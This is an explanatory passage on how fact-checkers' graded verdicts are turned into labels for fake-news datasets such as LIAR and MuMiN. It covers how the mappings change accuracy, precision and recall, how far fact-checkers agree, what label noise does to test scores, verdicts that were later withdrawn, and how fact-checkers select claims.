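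The training, validation and test sets that Pelrine and colleagues used together contain 1,047 statements rated Pants on Fire, 2,507 False, 2,103 Barely True, 2,627 Half True, 2,454 Mostly True and 2,053 True. The total is 12,791, slightly below the 12,836 that Wang released, partly because a loading error joined some test examples together.

If Half True counts as true, the fake class contains 1,047 + 2,507 + 2,103 = 5,657 statements, or 44.2 per cent of the total. The other mappings work the same way:

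| Treatment of the middle ratings | Fake | True | Share fake | Accuracy of always choosing the larger class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half True is true | 5,657 | 7,134 | 44.2% | 55.8% |
| Half True is fake | 8,284 | 4,507 | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Half True is left out | 5,657 | 4,507 | 55.7% | 55.7% |
| Half True and Barely True are both true | 3,554 | 9,237 | 27.8% | 72.2% |

The last column shows why accuracy figures from different mappings can't be compared. Pelrine and colleagues trained a version of BERT, a widely used language model, that reached 65.0 per cent on the test set with Half True counted as true. Calling every statement true would have scored 56.4 per cent under that mapping, so the model had learned something. With Half True counted as fake, a program that called every statement fake would score 64.6 per cent. Pelrine and colleagues therefore excluded studies that split the ratings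 differently when they compared their results with earlier ones.

Precision and recall can change even if the classifier flags the same statements. Suppose a classifier flags 80 per cent of the statements rated Barely True or worse, 50 per cent of those rated Half True, and 20 per cent of those rated Mostly True or True. With LIAR's counts, it would flag about 4,526 statements in the first group, 1,314 in the second and 901 in the third.

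| Treatment of Half True | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 67% | 80% | 74% |
| Fake | 87% | 70% | 74% |
| Left out | 83% | 80% | 80% |

The classifier flags the same statements in all three rows. A researcher who reported 87 per cent precision and one who reported 67 per cent might have built the same classifier. Leaving out Half True raises accuracy by six points because it removes the 2,627 statements on which the classifier does no better than a coin toss.

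The effect is different where most verdicts are negative. Pelrine and colleagues also collected LIAR-New, a set of 1,957 PolitiFact statements from October 2021 to November 2022. Only 147 were Half True, 99 Mostly True and 48 True. Counting Half True as fake instead of true raises the fake share only from 85 to 92 per cent, but it halves the true class from 294 statements to 147. Under the usual mapping, which counts Half True as true, a classifier's score on true statements therefore depends heavily on how it handles half-truths.

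The cut probably also explains part of the large difference in the share of false claims between two collections from PolitiFact. The share is 48 per cent in Popat and colleagues' data, which end in 2017, and 72.5 per cent among the PolitiFact statements in Chuai and colleagues' collection, which runs to 2023. The later period matters too, since LIAR-New suggests that PolitiFact's verdicts have become more negative. Anyone comparing the two figures without checking the mappings would attribute the whole difference to politicians or fact-checkers.

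### A program that sorts verdicts

PolitiFact's six ratings can be mapped by hand in a minute. MuMiN drew on 115 organisations writing in many languages, and some of their verdicts were whole sentences. Nielsen and McConville therefore trained a second classifier, which read only the verdict and not the claim. They built it as follows:

1. They collected 128,070 fact-checked claims through Google's fact-check search interface, together with whatever each organisation had entered as its verdict.
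2. They labelled 2,500 different verdicts by hand as misinformation, factual or other.
3. They translated the verdicts into English by machine and made four versions of each with different capitalisation, which gave 10,000 training examples.
4. They trained RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, to predict the class from the text of the verdict.
5. They tested it on 1,000 further verdicts that they had also labelled by hand.
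6. They ran it on the whole collection and excluded every claim whose verdict came out as "other".

The program reached a macro-F1 of 0.99 on the misinformation and factual classes, and 0.92 when "other" was included. The F1 for "other" alone must have been about 0.78 (3 × 0.92 − 2 × 0.99). A version that read the verdicts in their original languages scored 0.98 and 0.85, which implies about 0.59 for "other". The program was very good at recognising plain verdicts but noticeably worse at recognising those that should not have been in the dataset.

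The test set included repeated verdicts, so that each appeared about as often as in the full collection. This is the right way to estimate the overall error rate, but the score then depends heavily on common verdicts such as "False", which are easy. Long or unusual verdicts could have a much higher error rate without changing the average much.

A score of 0.99 measures how closely the program followed Nielsen and McConville's labelling rules, not whether the mapping is right. Under those rules, "mostly true" counted as factual, and "half true" and "half false" counted as misinformation. A verdict was "other" if the fact-checker did not know the answer or discussed the issue without judging the claim. The program classed "Broadly correct" as factual, "Three Pinocchios" as misinformation, and "Questionable", "More complex than that" and satire as "other". Someone who thinks a half-truth belongs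 in the true class would say that many of the answers scored as correct are mistakes.

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues describe how the project made these choices. Two social scientists met the dataset's developers, Nielsen and McConville, regularly for about eight months and wrote up the decisions with them. The result is a joint reflection, not an outside audit, but it gives more of the reasoning than technical papers usually do. The team had defined the task as a choice between "factual" and "misinformation" before it dealt with the verdicts, so every intermediate rating had to go into one class or out of the dataset. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues acknowledge that standardising the verdicts lost nuance and created new ambiguities, and use "half true" as their example.

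To reduce the ambiguity, the team kept only claims on which the fact-checkers' verdicts were unanimous. This can remove a claim that one organisation called true and another called false, but it does not remove a claim that only one organisation checked and rated half true, since there is no other verdict to disagree with.

About 95 per cent of the claims in the finished MuMiN dataset were misinformation. The team decided against adding articles from trusted news sources to balance the classes, partly because the classifier might then learn to tell the added articles from the original claims. With so few factual claims, the rule for half-truths may have had a large effect. The largest version has 12,914 claims, of which fewer than 700 are factual. If even 5 per cent of all claims were rated half-true, counting them as factual would roughly double the factual class.

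Domínguez Hernández and colleagues also point out that rating scales can be lopsided. A fact-checker may have one rating for fully true claims and several for claims that are partly or wholly inaccurate. Splitting every scale at its midpoint would then look consistent but draw the line between fake and true at different degrees of inaccuracy for different organisations.

### Keeping each fact-checker's own labels

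Some researchers avoid the common scale. Augenstein, Lioma and colleagues (2019) collected 34,918 claims from 26 websites for *MultiFC* and found 165 different labels. Some sites used two labels and others more than twenty. FactCheck.org labelled a claim by Donald Trump about car imports "distorts", which is hard to place on a scale from true to false. So are "misattributed", "not the whole story" and "grass roots movement!", and the websites' guidelines often did not settle where such labels belonged. The team merged only obvious duplicates within a site, such as "distorts" and "distorts the facts", and discarded labels that occurred fewer than five times.

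Their classifier treats each website as a separate task but learns from all of them at once. It converts a claim, with any evidence from the web, into an embedding *h*, and it learns an embedding *l* for every label. It scores each label by the dot product *l·h*, excludes labels that the claim's website does not use, and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. If claims labelled "distorts" on one site resemble claims labelled "mostly false" on another, training should give the two labels similar embeddings, and a site with few examples can benefit from the others.

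Nobody has to decide in advance what "distorts" means, which is an advantage. But the best version reached a macro-F1 of only 49.2 per cent, and it still outputs one website's label. A social media company deciding whether to attach a warning must then map that label to a decision. The mapping is easier to change at this stage because the classifier doesn't have to be retrained.

### Graded labels

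One compromise is to use a common scale with more than two steps. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) sorted 61,514 claims in 30 languages into False, Mostly False, Partly False/Misleading, Mostly True and True. They started from X-Fact, a multilingual dataset that Gupta and Srikumar released in 2021 with tables for translating verdicts, which they had matched partly by automatic synonym detection and partly by manual translation. Saju and colleagues added newer verdicts by hand and consulted the fact-checkers' definitions where necessary.

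Their scale puts "pants on fire" under False. This loses little, because both ratings mean that a claim is inaccurate, and "pants on fire" only adds that it is ridiculous. "Half-true" becomes Partly False/Misleading, which is a fair description, though the name isn't neutral. Anyone who later reduces the five classes to two by looking for the word "false" will count half-truths as fake, perhaps without noticing that they made a choice.

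Ordinary training methods also ignore the order of the grades. *A Survey on Natural Language Processing for Fake News Detection* (2018) notes that they treat mistaking a True statement for False, a serious error, the same as mistaking it for Mostly True, a minor one. Suppose PolitiFact rated a statement True, and two classifiers each give that rating a probability of 0.4. The first puts the remaining 0.6 on Mostly True and the second on Pants on Fire. The standard penalty is −log 0.4, or about 0.92, for both. Measured by average distance along the scale, the first is wrong by 0.6 steps and the second by 3.

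One remedy is to number the ratings from 0 to 5 and penalise the distance between the predicted and actual numbers. This assumes that adjacent ratings are equally far apart, which is doubtful for PolitiFact's scale, especially for False and Pants on Fire. Alternatively, the classifier can make five yes-or-no predictions, such as whether the rating is Half True or worse and whether it is Mostly False or worse. This method relies only on the order of the ratings. Each prediction splits the scale into two classes at a different point, and the user can choose which split to use after training.

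Training on a full rating scale can improve a classifier even when it only has to choose between two classes. Pelrine and colleagues trained one version of RoBERTa on LIAR's six ratings and another on the usual two classes, then tested both on the two-class task. The version trained on six ratings reached 64.7 per cent accuracy against 63.5, and an F1 of 64.1 against 62.1. It also did better on LIAR-New. The gains are small, but they require no extra labelling because LIAR already includes the six ratings.

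### A third class

With a third label between fake and true, researchers don't have to force half-truths into either category. *Beware of deception* (2023) uses true, half-true and false, and gives its program both the claim and evidence, which is a shortened version of the justification PolitiFact published with the statement. One of its examples is the half-true statement that Rick Scott "cut education to pay for even more tax breaks" for large corporations. A reader can't tell from the sentence what it leaves out, so a half-true label makes little sense for a program that is given only the claim.

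A class called "other" is harder to justify. CT-FAN-22, a competition dataset, converts verdicts from 20 websites into False, Partially False, True and Other. Pelrine and colleagues argue that "other" means only that the dataset contains no clear verdict on the item, not that the claim is impossible to verify. They recommend leaving it out, partly because most other datasets have no equivalent. Removing it raised the F1 of their LIAR-trained RoBERTa from 26.8 to 36.5 per cent, but part of the improvement was automatic because they had previously marked every answer on those items wrong.

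A program can give a third answer even when the labels have only two classes. Gaddam and colleagues' system looked for evidence and could answer "uncertain", which its basic version did for about 70 per cent of LIAR statements and a more elaborate version for 82 per cent. To score the system against two classes, they counted "uncertain" as false in one calculation and as true in another. The elaborate version's macro-F1 was 36.3 per cent with "uncertain" as false and 44.4 per cent with it as true. The usual LIAR mapping may have raised the second figure, since it makes true the larger class. If Half True had been counted as fake, treating "uncertain" as false might well have scored higher.

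### Checking whether the mapping matters

The simplest check is to repeat an analysis under another mapping. Chuai and colleagues did this in their study of which politicians appear in fact-checked statements. Their main analysis counted mixed verdicts as false. They then removed the statements with mixed verdicts, leaving 29,596 of 35,014, and reported qualitatively the same findings.

Removing the half-truths made the partisan difference somewhat larger. In the main analysis, false statements were 88 per cent more likely than true ones to mention Democrats and 26.5 per cent less likely to mention Republicans. Without the half-truths, the coefficients convert to odds roughly 99 per cent higher and 37 per cent lower. The direction of the result stayed the same, but anyone quoting the exact percentages should also say how the study treated mixed verdicts.

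This was a statistical comparison of statements. A classifier could be more sensitive to the mapping, which affects its training as well as its score. A researcher can separate the two effects by training the same program under each mapping and testing every version under each mapping. For LIAR, three treatments of Half True would give nine results. If the scores differ mainly according to the mapping used in the test, the versions have learned much the same thing and the mapping mostly affects how they are scored. If the versions score very differently on the same test, the training labels have changed what they learned.

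Publishing results by original verdict takes even less work. If a paper reports how many statements of each rating the classifier flagged, readers can calculate precision and recall under whichever mapping they prefer, as in the invented example above. They can also see whether the classifier treats half-truths more like true statements or false ones, which they can't tell from a single two-class score. This requires the dataset to keep the fact-checker's verdict beside the two-class label.

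## How far fact-checkers agree, and how much error the labels carry

Even with a sensible mapping, any mistakes in the verdicts carry over into the labels. These mistakes are hard to count because a fact-check is often the most thorough published investigation of a claim, so there is nothing more reliable to compare it with. Researchers have instead compared fact-checkers with each other. If two of them reach opposite conclusions about the same claim, at least one must be wrong. Two that agree are probably right, though they may have made the same mistake.

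### Whether a claim is false, and how false

Early comparisons seemed to contradict each other. Michelle Amazeen found that fact-checkers' verdicts on political advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 American presidential campaigns were consistent. *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics* (Marietta, Barker and Bowser, 2015) found substantial differences in what three fact-checking sites had published about climate change, racism and the national debt. According to a summary in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), the sites agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the debt, and only PolitiFact had assessed the influence of racism.

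These studies measured different things. Amazeen treated all degrees of inaccuracy as the same because One Pinocchio did not consistently correspond to Mostly True, as Amazeen told the journalism institute Poynter (2017). Marietta and colleagues compared how the sites treated whole topics. Two fact-checkers can give different impressions of the national debt by rating different statements about it, without contradicting each other on any single statement. Amazeen's result is therefore more relevant to two-class labels.

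*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker on statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential race. Two people read 1,178 fact-checks from PolitiFact and 325 from the Post and found 77 statements that both organisations had checked. The verdicts matched on 49 of these, or 64 per cent. The organisations agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements in the Half True to Mostly False range.

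The disagreement looked worse when Lim reduced the ratings to two classes. In an earlier draft, which covered 71 shared claims, Lim described 14 pairs of ratings as completely opposite. Poynter counted 15 and pointed out that none were opposites on the original scales. No claim with the best rating from one organisation had either of the two worst ratings from the other. In at least seven of the 15 pairs, the ratings were next to each other but fell on different sides of the line between the two classes, such as Mostly False from PolitiFact and Two Pinocchios from the Post. A researcher who builds a two-class dataset divides the ratings in the same way, and would label such a claim fake or true depending on which organisation's verdict came first in the file.

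Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, had far more material, because the Post had compiled a database of 30,573 false or misleading statements that Donald Trump made as president. They searched it for 513 Trump statements that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse, and found 77.4 per cent of them. For the 109 statements that both organisations had rated, the correlation in severity was 0.45, where 1 would mean that the ratings rose and fell exactly together and 0 that they were unrelated. The Post's ratings looked almost random for statements that PolitiFact had rated Half True, but were nearly always severe for those it had rated Pants on Fire. Most differences were one step. One of the larger differences was over Trump's claim to have won awards for environmental protection. The Post gave it four Pinocchios, while PolitiFact rated it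 Half True because Trump had received a personal award for donating land in New York State.

Markowitz and colleagues conclude that PolitiFact and the Post agreed almost completely on whether a statement was true or false. Part of this agreement follows from the design, because the Post's database left out statements that it considered accurate. A statement that the Post had checked and accepted would therefore be missing, just like one it had never checked. The database lacked 35 per cent of the statements that PolitiFact rated Half True and about 20 per cent of those it rated lower, as one would expect if the Post had accepted some of the half-truths. Markowitz and colleagues also looked up 100 random PolitiFact statements on two other sites, which avoids this problem. Snopes had checked eight and FactCheck.org 21, and neither disagreed with PolitiFact about truth or falsity. With no disagreements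 in only 29 comparisons, the usual rule of thumb still allows a disagreement rate of up to about 10 per cent.

### One contradiction in 749 pairs

Lee and colleagues automated the search for shared claims. They collected 11,639 fact-checks from Snopes and 10,710 from PolitiFact, published between January 2016 and August 2022. They then compared the wording of the claims using a method that gives more weight to rare words. They counted claims as matching if the similarity score was at least 0.5, and found 749 Snopes claims with a match at PolitiFact.

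The ratings were identical for 521 of the pairs, or 69.6 per cent, with Pants on Fire counted as False. Lee and colleagues then merged False with Mostly False and True with Mostly True. That resolved only 35 of the 228 differences and left 193, or 25.8 per cent of all pairs. Finally, they read all 228 pairs that had started with different ratings and recorded the reason for each:

| Reason for the difference | Pairs | Example |
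|---|---|---|
| Snopes has ratings that PolitiFact lacks | 98 | Miscaptioned, Scam or Satire at Snopes |
| The fact-checkers focused on different things | 59 | A claimed 21 per cent pay rise for Congress: False at Snopes, Mostly False at PolitiFact |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 | Five people died in the Capitol riot: True at Snopes. Only one person died: False at PolitiFact |
| One fact-check came earlier | 13 | The rapper DMX had a COVID-19 vaccine days before a heart attack: Unproven at Snopes, False at PolitiFact three days later |
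| The conclusions conflicted | 1 | Ben Carson wanted to strip illegal immigrants of citizenship for voting: Mostly True at Snopes, Mostly False at PolitiFact |

The largest group of disagreements arises because fact-checkers use different rating categories. PolitiFact has no equivalent of Snopes's *Miscaptioned* and would have to rate the same claim by how false it is. *VeriTaS* (2026), a dataset of 36,000 fact-checked claims, avoids this problem by splitting each verdict into four questions: whether the images or videos are authentic, whether the claim presents them in the right context, whether the claim is true, and whether missing context makes it misleading. Two fact-checkers can agree on all four and still publish different ratings if their categories differ.

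In the pay-rise example, both fact-checkers found that congressional salaries had not changed since 2009. PolitiFact chose Mostly False because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up. The two verdicts on the Capitol riot are consistent and only look contradictory because the program treated two claims as one. The single conflict was about how to interpret a 2014 column in which Carson wrote that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Snopes took this to mean immigrants, but PolitiFact argued that it could include any American.

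"Different focus" arguably understates the disagreement, since the fact-checkers made different judgments about whether a bigger office budget makes a claim about pay slightly less false. But most two-class mappings would label both verdicts fake, so this difference would not affect the training data.

Lee and colleagues read only the pairs with different ratings, so false matches may remain among the pairs with identical ratings. When they tested their matching method on Lim's data, a quarter of the pairs it found were not real matches. If the same proportion applied here, about 187 of the 749 pairs would be wrong. The manual check found 57, so another 130 might be among the pairs with identical ratings, where two unrelated claims both happened to be rated False. Removing all 187 would leave the share of identical ratings at about 70 per cent, but the single contradiction would then be one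 in roughly 560 pairs. The method also missed 31 per cent of the real matches in Lim's data, probably those with less similar wording.

Studies of other fact-checkers give similar figures. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of five Brazilian organisations during the 2022 presidential election, in which 97 of 142 overlapping fact-checks (68 per cent) had matching verdicts. For *Are Fact-Checking Tools Reliable?* (2024), Yang, Christensen and colleagues entered 1,000 COVID-19 claims that fact-checkers had already rated false into Google's fact-check search. Of the 273 relevant results, 92 per cent were rated False or Partly False, although some may have been the original fact-check rather than a second opinion.

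*Investigating Characteristics, Biases and Evolution of Fact-Checked Claims on the Web* (Gangopadhyay, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2024) identified 2,450 similar claims across seven websites and found none that one site called true and another false. However, the study used these two labels only for claims rated entirely true or entirely false, and put ratings such as Mostly True under "mixture", so the two verdicts on Carson would not have counted as a conflict either.

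Established fact-checkers rarely contradict each other on the facts of the same claim. Their ratings differ mostly because they use different rating categories, check slightly different claims, or disagree about how accurate a claim is.

### The same material on the same scale

Mismatched scales don't fully explain why fact-checkers disagree, because they also disagree when they use the same scale. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), three professional fact-checkers researched the same 207 news articles, which Facebook had selected partly because its software flagged them as likely to be false or misleading. The fact-checkers classified each article as true, misleading, false or can't tell. All three chose the same answer for 49.3 per cent of the articles, two of the three agreed on 42.0 per cent, and all three differed on the remaining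 8.7 per cent. When they rated accuracy on a numerical scale, the average correlation between two fact-checkers was 0.69 for non-political articles and 0.56 for political ones.

Raw agreement can be misleading when one answer is very common. If two fact-checkers each called 80 per cent of claims false at random, they would agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Researchers therefore often report kappa, which is (*P* − *C*) / (1 − *C*), where *P* is the observed agreement and *C* the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Allen and colleagues' fact-checkers had a kappa of 0.38.

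Agreement can be much higher on a narrower task. For *TSVer* (2025), annotators compared claims from fact-checking sites with statistical time series and sorted them into four classes, with a kappa of 0.77. This is not directly comparable with Allen and colleagues' kappa because *TSVer* uses a version that sets chance agreement at one in four. The *TSVer* kappa implies that two annotators agreed about 83 per cent of the time. Two of Allen and colleagues' fact-checkers agreed about 63 per cent of the time (49.3 plus a third of 42.0), which would be a kappa of 0.51 by the *TSVer* formula. Using the same formula narrows the gap, but it is still large. Rating a news article is a broader task because an article contains many claims, and each fact-checker has to decide which ones matter.

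Single claims can also be hard to label, even with only two possible answers. The experts who verified claims from AI-written news reports for *NewsBench* (2026) had an alpha of just 0.39 (alpha is an agreement measure similar to kappa). One claim was that most states openly say the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether the evidence supported "most".

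The low rate of contradiction between Snopes and PolitiFact comes from short claims that these two experienced organisations both chose to check and felt able to rate, so it can't be applied to every label made from a verdict. Labels for whole articles or vaguely worded claims probably depend more on who assigned them.

### Turning disagreement into an error rate

One way to estimate label noise, the useful quantity for training, is to assume that two fact-checkers each give the wrong two-class answer at the same rate *e* and that their mistakes are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The first is wrong and the second right with probability *e*(1 − *e*), and the reverse is equally likely, so they disagree at a rate of 2*e*(1 − *e*).

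Setting this equal to 0.258, the rate at which Snopes and PolitiFact differed after Lee and colleagues merged the ratings, gives *e* = (1 − √(1 − 2 × 0.258)) / 2, or about 15 per cent. The answer changes enormously with the definition of disagreement:

| What counts as a disagreement | Pairs | Disagreement rate | Implied *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any difference after merging ratings | 193 of 749 | 25.8% | 15% |
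| The same, without the 57 pairs of different claims | 136 of 692 | 19.7% | 11% |
| Only timing differences and the contradiction | 14 of 692 | 2.0% | 1% |
| Only the contradiction | 1 of 692 | 0.14% | 0.07% |

The second row assumes that all 57 pairs still had different ratings after the merger. The first two rows overstate factual error because they include pairs in which both fact-checkers had the facts right. When Snopes chose Miscaptioned and PolitiFact chose False, neither made a mistake, but the formula counts one of the two ratings as an error.

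The formula can also understate error, because two fact-checkers who make the same mistake agree with each other. Suppose they both check 1,000 claims. On 50, both rely on the same incorrect official figure and reach the wrong verdict. On the other 950, each makes independent mistakes 1 per cent of the time. They will disagree on about 19 claims, and the formula will give an error rate of about 1 per cent, although the real rate for each fact-checker is about 6 per cent.

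Fact-checkers are not fully independent of one another. PolitiFact's article on DMX cited the earlier one from Snopes. Gangopadhyay and colleagues found that Snopes had been first to check 71 per cent of the claims it shared with other sites, sometimes by as much as 15 years, so the others often had a published verdict to consult. Consulting earlier checks is good journalism, but it makes agreement weaker evidence that the verdict is right. The claims that several organisations check may also be easier than average, since *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) suggests that prominent and easily debunked stories attract the most fact-checkers.

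The two error rates need not be equal either. If one fact-checker were wrong 5 per cent of the time and the other 23 per cent, they would disagree on about 26 per cent of claims, almost exactly the observed figure. Comparing their verdicts would not show which one was the better source of labels.

A more direct method is to re-investigate a random sample of claims. This is expensive, and reviewers sometimes check only suspicious cases. For *NewsBench*, a senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that experts had marked true and an AI model had flagged as false. In 60 per cent of them, the model was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. One such claim was that all restrictions on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Such a review finds bad labels efficiently, but 60 per cent is not the error rate for the whole dataset, because the review covered only claims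 on which the model and the experts disagreed.

### What wrong labels do to a test score

Suppose a classifier gives the correct answer for a share *a* of the test texts, and a share *e* of the test labels are wrong. Its output matches the label when both are right or, because there are only two classes, when both are wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, its measured accuracy is

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

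A classifier that is right 90 per cent of the time, tested on labels with 15 per cent noise, will score 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15, or 78 per cent. Other combinations give these scores:

| True accuracy | Score with 1% noise | Score with 5% noise | Score with 15% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.0% | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| 95% | 94.1% | 90.5% | 81.5% |
| 90% | 89.2% | 86.0% | 78.0% |
| 80% | 79.4% | 77.0% | 71.0% |
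| 70% | 69.6% | 68.0% | 64.0% |

Label noise lowers the scores of good classifiers most, so it makes classifiers look more alike. The difference between two scores is the real difference multiplied by 1 − 2*e*, where *e* is the share of labels that are wrong. With 15 per cent noise, a real advantage of five points shrinks to 3.5, which might go undetected with a small test set.

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of true accuracy from a measured score *m*: *a* = (*m* − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*). The BERT model that scored 65.0 per cent on LIAR's two-class test would have a true accuracy of about 71 per cent if 15 per cent of the labels were wrong, and 67 per cent if 5 per cent were. Label noise therefore explains only a small part of the poor results on LIAR, even on a pessimistic estimate.

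The correction works only if the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the labels. That may be roughly true of typing errors in a dataset, but errors from verdicts often follow a pattern. If a mapping labels every correctly attributed quotation true, whatever its content, the classifier can learn this rule in training and be marked correct for following it in the test. In the extreme case, a classifier that reproduced every label, including the 15 per cent that are wrong, would score 100 per cent when its true accuracy was 85 per cent. The formula would then adjust the score in the wrong direction. Patterned errors are also a problem for noise-tolerant training, because they are harder to average out than random ones.

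The smaller class can also have a high error rate even when the overall rate is low. Suppose a dataset has 950 claims labelled fake and 50 labelled true, roughly the balance in MuMiN. If 20 of the fake labels and ten of the true labels are wrong, the overall error rate is only 3 per cent, but a fifth of the true labels are wrong, and any precision or recall figure for true claims will be unreliable. A researcher who checks a sample of labels should therefore draw enough from each class to estimate the two error rates separately.

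### Verdicts that change

A label can also become wrong after the researcher has collected it. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues recount that for most of 2020, Western media widely dismissed the idea that COVID-19 had come from a laboratory in Wuhan as a conspiracy theory. Early in 2021, growing calls to take the idea seriously led to further investigation, and fact-checkers changed their position. During the controversy, Facebook's software wrongly labelled a news article critical of the World Health Organization as misinformation, and the company corrected the label after the outlet complained of censorship.

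In September 2020, PolitiFact gave its worst rating, Pants on Fire, to a claim that the coronavirus was man-made in a laboratory. In May 2021 it removed the fact-check from its database and called the claim disputed, without deciding that it was true. The appropriate correction to a two-class dataset would therefore be to remove the example rather than relabel it as true.

A dataset downloaded before the withdrawal still includes the claim as an ordinary fake example. A dataset of PolitiFact's ratings collected afterwards might not include it at all. Researchers using either dataset would not see that the verdict had changed unless they compared the two versions or read the note on the archived page.

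If a researcher has matched 500 posts to the claim, all 500 get the outdated verdict, and a classifier may learn to treat any mention of a laboratory origin as a sign of fake news. Some of those posts might only have said that the virus could have escaped from a laboratory, not that someone made it there. Editing a claim can also change what would make it false. For their COVID-19 searches, Jiang and colleagues shortened the false quotation to the claim that the virus was man-made. The quotation would still be false whatever scientists found out about the virus, but the truth of the shortened claim depends on the virus's origin.

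Some labels go out of date even though the fact-checker never revises them. PolitiFact's archive includes a 2012 claim that American unemployment had been above 8 per cent for 43 consecutive months. Anyone who repeated that sentence in 2019 would have been wrong, whatever PolitiFact concluded in 2012. A classifier given the sentence without its date cannot tell the 2012 claim from the 2019 one.

Researchers can limit these problems by storing the address of each fact-check, its publication date, the original verdict and the date of collection. They can then download the pages again before each release of the dataset and list every verdict that has changed or disappeared. Websites also lose pages when they move or close, so someone has to check whether the fact-checker actually withdrew each missing verdict. It is also useful to keep the old verdict beside the new one, because a historian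 studying what platforms treated as misinformation in 2020 needs the original, although somebody training a classifier for current use should remove it.

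## Which claims fact-checkers choose to check

Even if every verdict were right, a classifier trained on them would learn from an unrepresentative set of claims. Fact-checkers read far more claims than they write about, and most look for statements that are probably wrong. They rarely publish the claims they passed over, so selection bias is harder to measure than disagreement about verdicts.

### How a claim gets chosen

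Journalists at FactCheck.org, a project of the Annenberg Public Policy Center, search transcripts and videos for factual statements. According to *Our Process*, they cover the Sunday talk shows, almost everything the president says in public, major debates in Congress and television advertisements. In presidential campaigns, they review most of the advertisements. Among other federal races, they cover only those that nonpartisan sources call competitive, which in 2014 meant eight Senate races, so they would probably have missed a false advertisement in a race for a safe seat.

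Readers suggest many of the other candidates, and Markowitz and colleagues report that Snopes chooses topics mainly by reader interest. PolitiFact has also examined posts that Facebook and TikTok flagged as doubtful. In both cases, somebody outside the newsroom had already found the claim interesting or doubtful.

The journalists then decide which candidates deserve an article. Adair (2013), in *Principles of PolitiFact*, lists five questions:

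1. Does the statement rest on a fact that someone can verify?
2. Does it leave an impression that may be misleading?
3. Is it significant, as opposed to a slip of the tongue?
4. Are other people likely to repeat it?
5. Would a typical person wonder whether it is true?

PolitiFact later changed the second question to whether the statement seems misleading or sounds wrong, which makes the journalist's suspicion an explicit reason for checking the statement. Other organisations use similar tests. FactCheckNI, in Northern Ireland, asks whether a claim is important and checkable, and prefers well-defined claims and public data (*Process*). The American site Check Your Fact wants claims that are cleanly worded and either timely or interesting to readers (*Our Methodology*). Vague insinuations and rumours about private matters are common on social media but will often fail these tests.

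Fact-checkers also consider a claim's reach. *What makes a claim checkworthy?* (2025) combines interviews with ten fact-checkers from six organisations in Germany and Austria with an analysis of 9,189 claims that published fact-checks had linked to. The interviewees feared that a premature fact-check would publicise a false claim further, so they used its reach to judge whether the public needed a correction. Many of the checked claims came from alternative media, but fact-checkers often took these up only if people had also shared them on social media, where likes and shares gave some idea of the audience. The interviewees also discussed how directly a claim affected people's lives, but had no way to quantify this. Chuai and colleagues likewise describe potential harm and urgency as reasons for checking one claim before another.

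These habits leave out claims that have just appeared, and probably many that circulate in small groups. The German-speaking fact-checkers wrote mainly for people unsettled by misinformation who had not yet joined a conspiracy scene. A rumour that only committed believers share may therefore never receive a verdict.

*The truth game* (2025) studies selection on a wider scale, using 40 interviews and 3,154 debunking articles from more than 20 organisations in eight countries. However, published articles only show which claims fact-checkers accepted. To learn about rejected claims, researchers have to rely on what fact-checkers remember and are willing to tell them.

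### Dropping claims that turn out to be true

When FactCheck.org's journalists suspect that a statement is wrong, they ask the speaker for evidence. If the evidence shows that the statement is accurate, they drop it. They explain in *Our Process* that their mission is to reduce deception in politics, so they concentrate on false and misleading claims.

This is a sensible use of a small staff's time, but it makes selection depend on the verdict. Suppose the journalists look into 50 suspicious statements by each of two senators, and the first senator is right 40 times and the second 10 times. The website would carry 10 critical articles about the first senator and 40 about the second. A researcher who collected them would have no true examples, although half of the 100 statements were accurate.

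PolitiFact and Snopes publish some favourable verdicts. In Chuai and colleagues' collection, which runs from 2008 to 2023, 27.5 per cent of PolitiFact's statements and 27.4 per cent of Snopes' are classed as true, counting Mostly True as true. PolitiFact's share fell from 35 per cent in LIAR to 7.5 per cent in LIAR-New. Politicians and social media users may have become less accurate in between, but PolitiFact was also choosing from different material. Because fact-checkers choose which claims to check, these percentages can't be used to estimate how often people tell the truth.

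### How much goes unchecked

Markowitz and colleagues found only 938 statements by Donald Trump from his first term at PolitiFact, compared with 30,573 in the Washington Post's database. The Post tried to cover every topic and claim, starting with a survey of Trump's first 100 days and then keeping a daily tally until he left office, while PolitiFact applied its usual tests of newsworthiness. Some of the difference arises because the Post logged a claim again when Trump repeated it.

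Neither collection is a representative sample of what Trump said. The Post's collection leaves out accurate statements, and only 64 of the 577 PolitiFact verdicts that Markowitz and colleagues used in their comparisons were True or Mostly True.

The organisations also chose different claims to check under the next president, Joe Biden. In his first 100 days, the Post published 78 fact-checks, while PolitiFact rated 11 of his statements Half True or worse. Only six of those 11 were on the Post's list.

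Snopes and PolitiFact overlap even less. Lee and colleagues found 749 matching claims, which were 6.4 per cent of the Snopes claims they had collected. Correcting for the known errors of their matching method raises this only to about 7 per cent. A researcher who builds a dataset from PolitiFact instead of Snopes will therefore get almost entirely different claims.

### Famous politicians receive most of the checks

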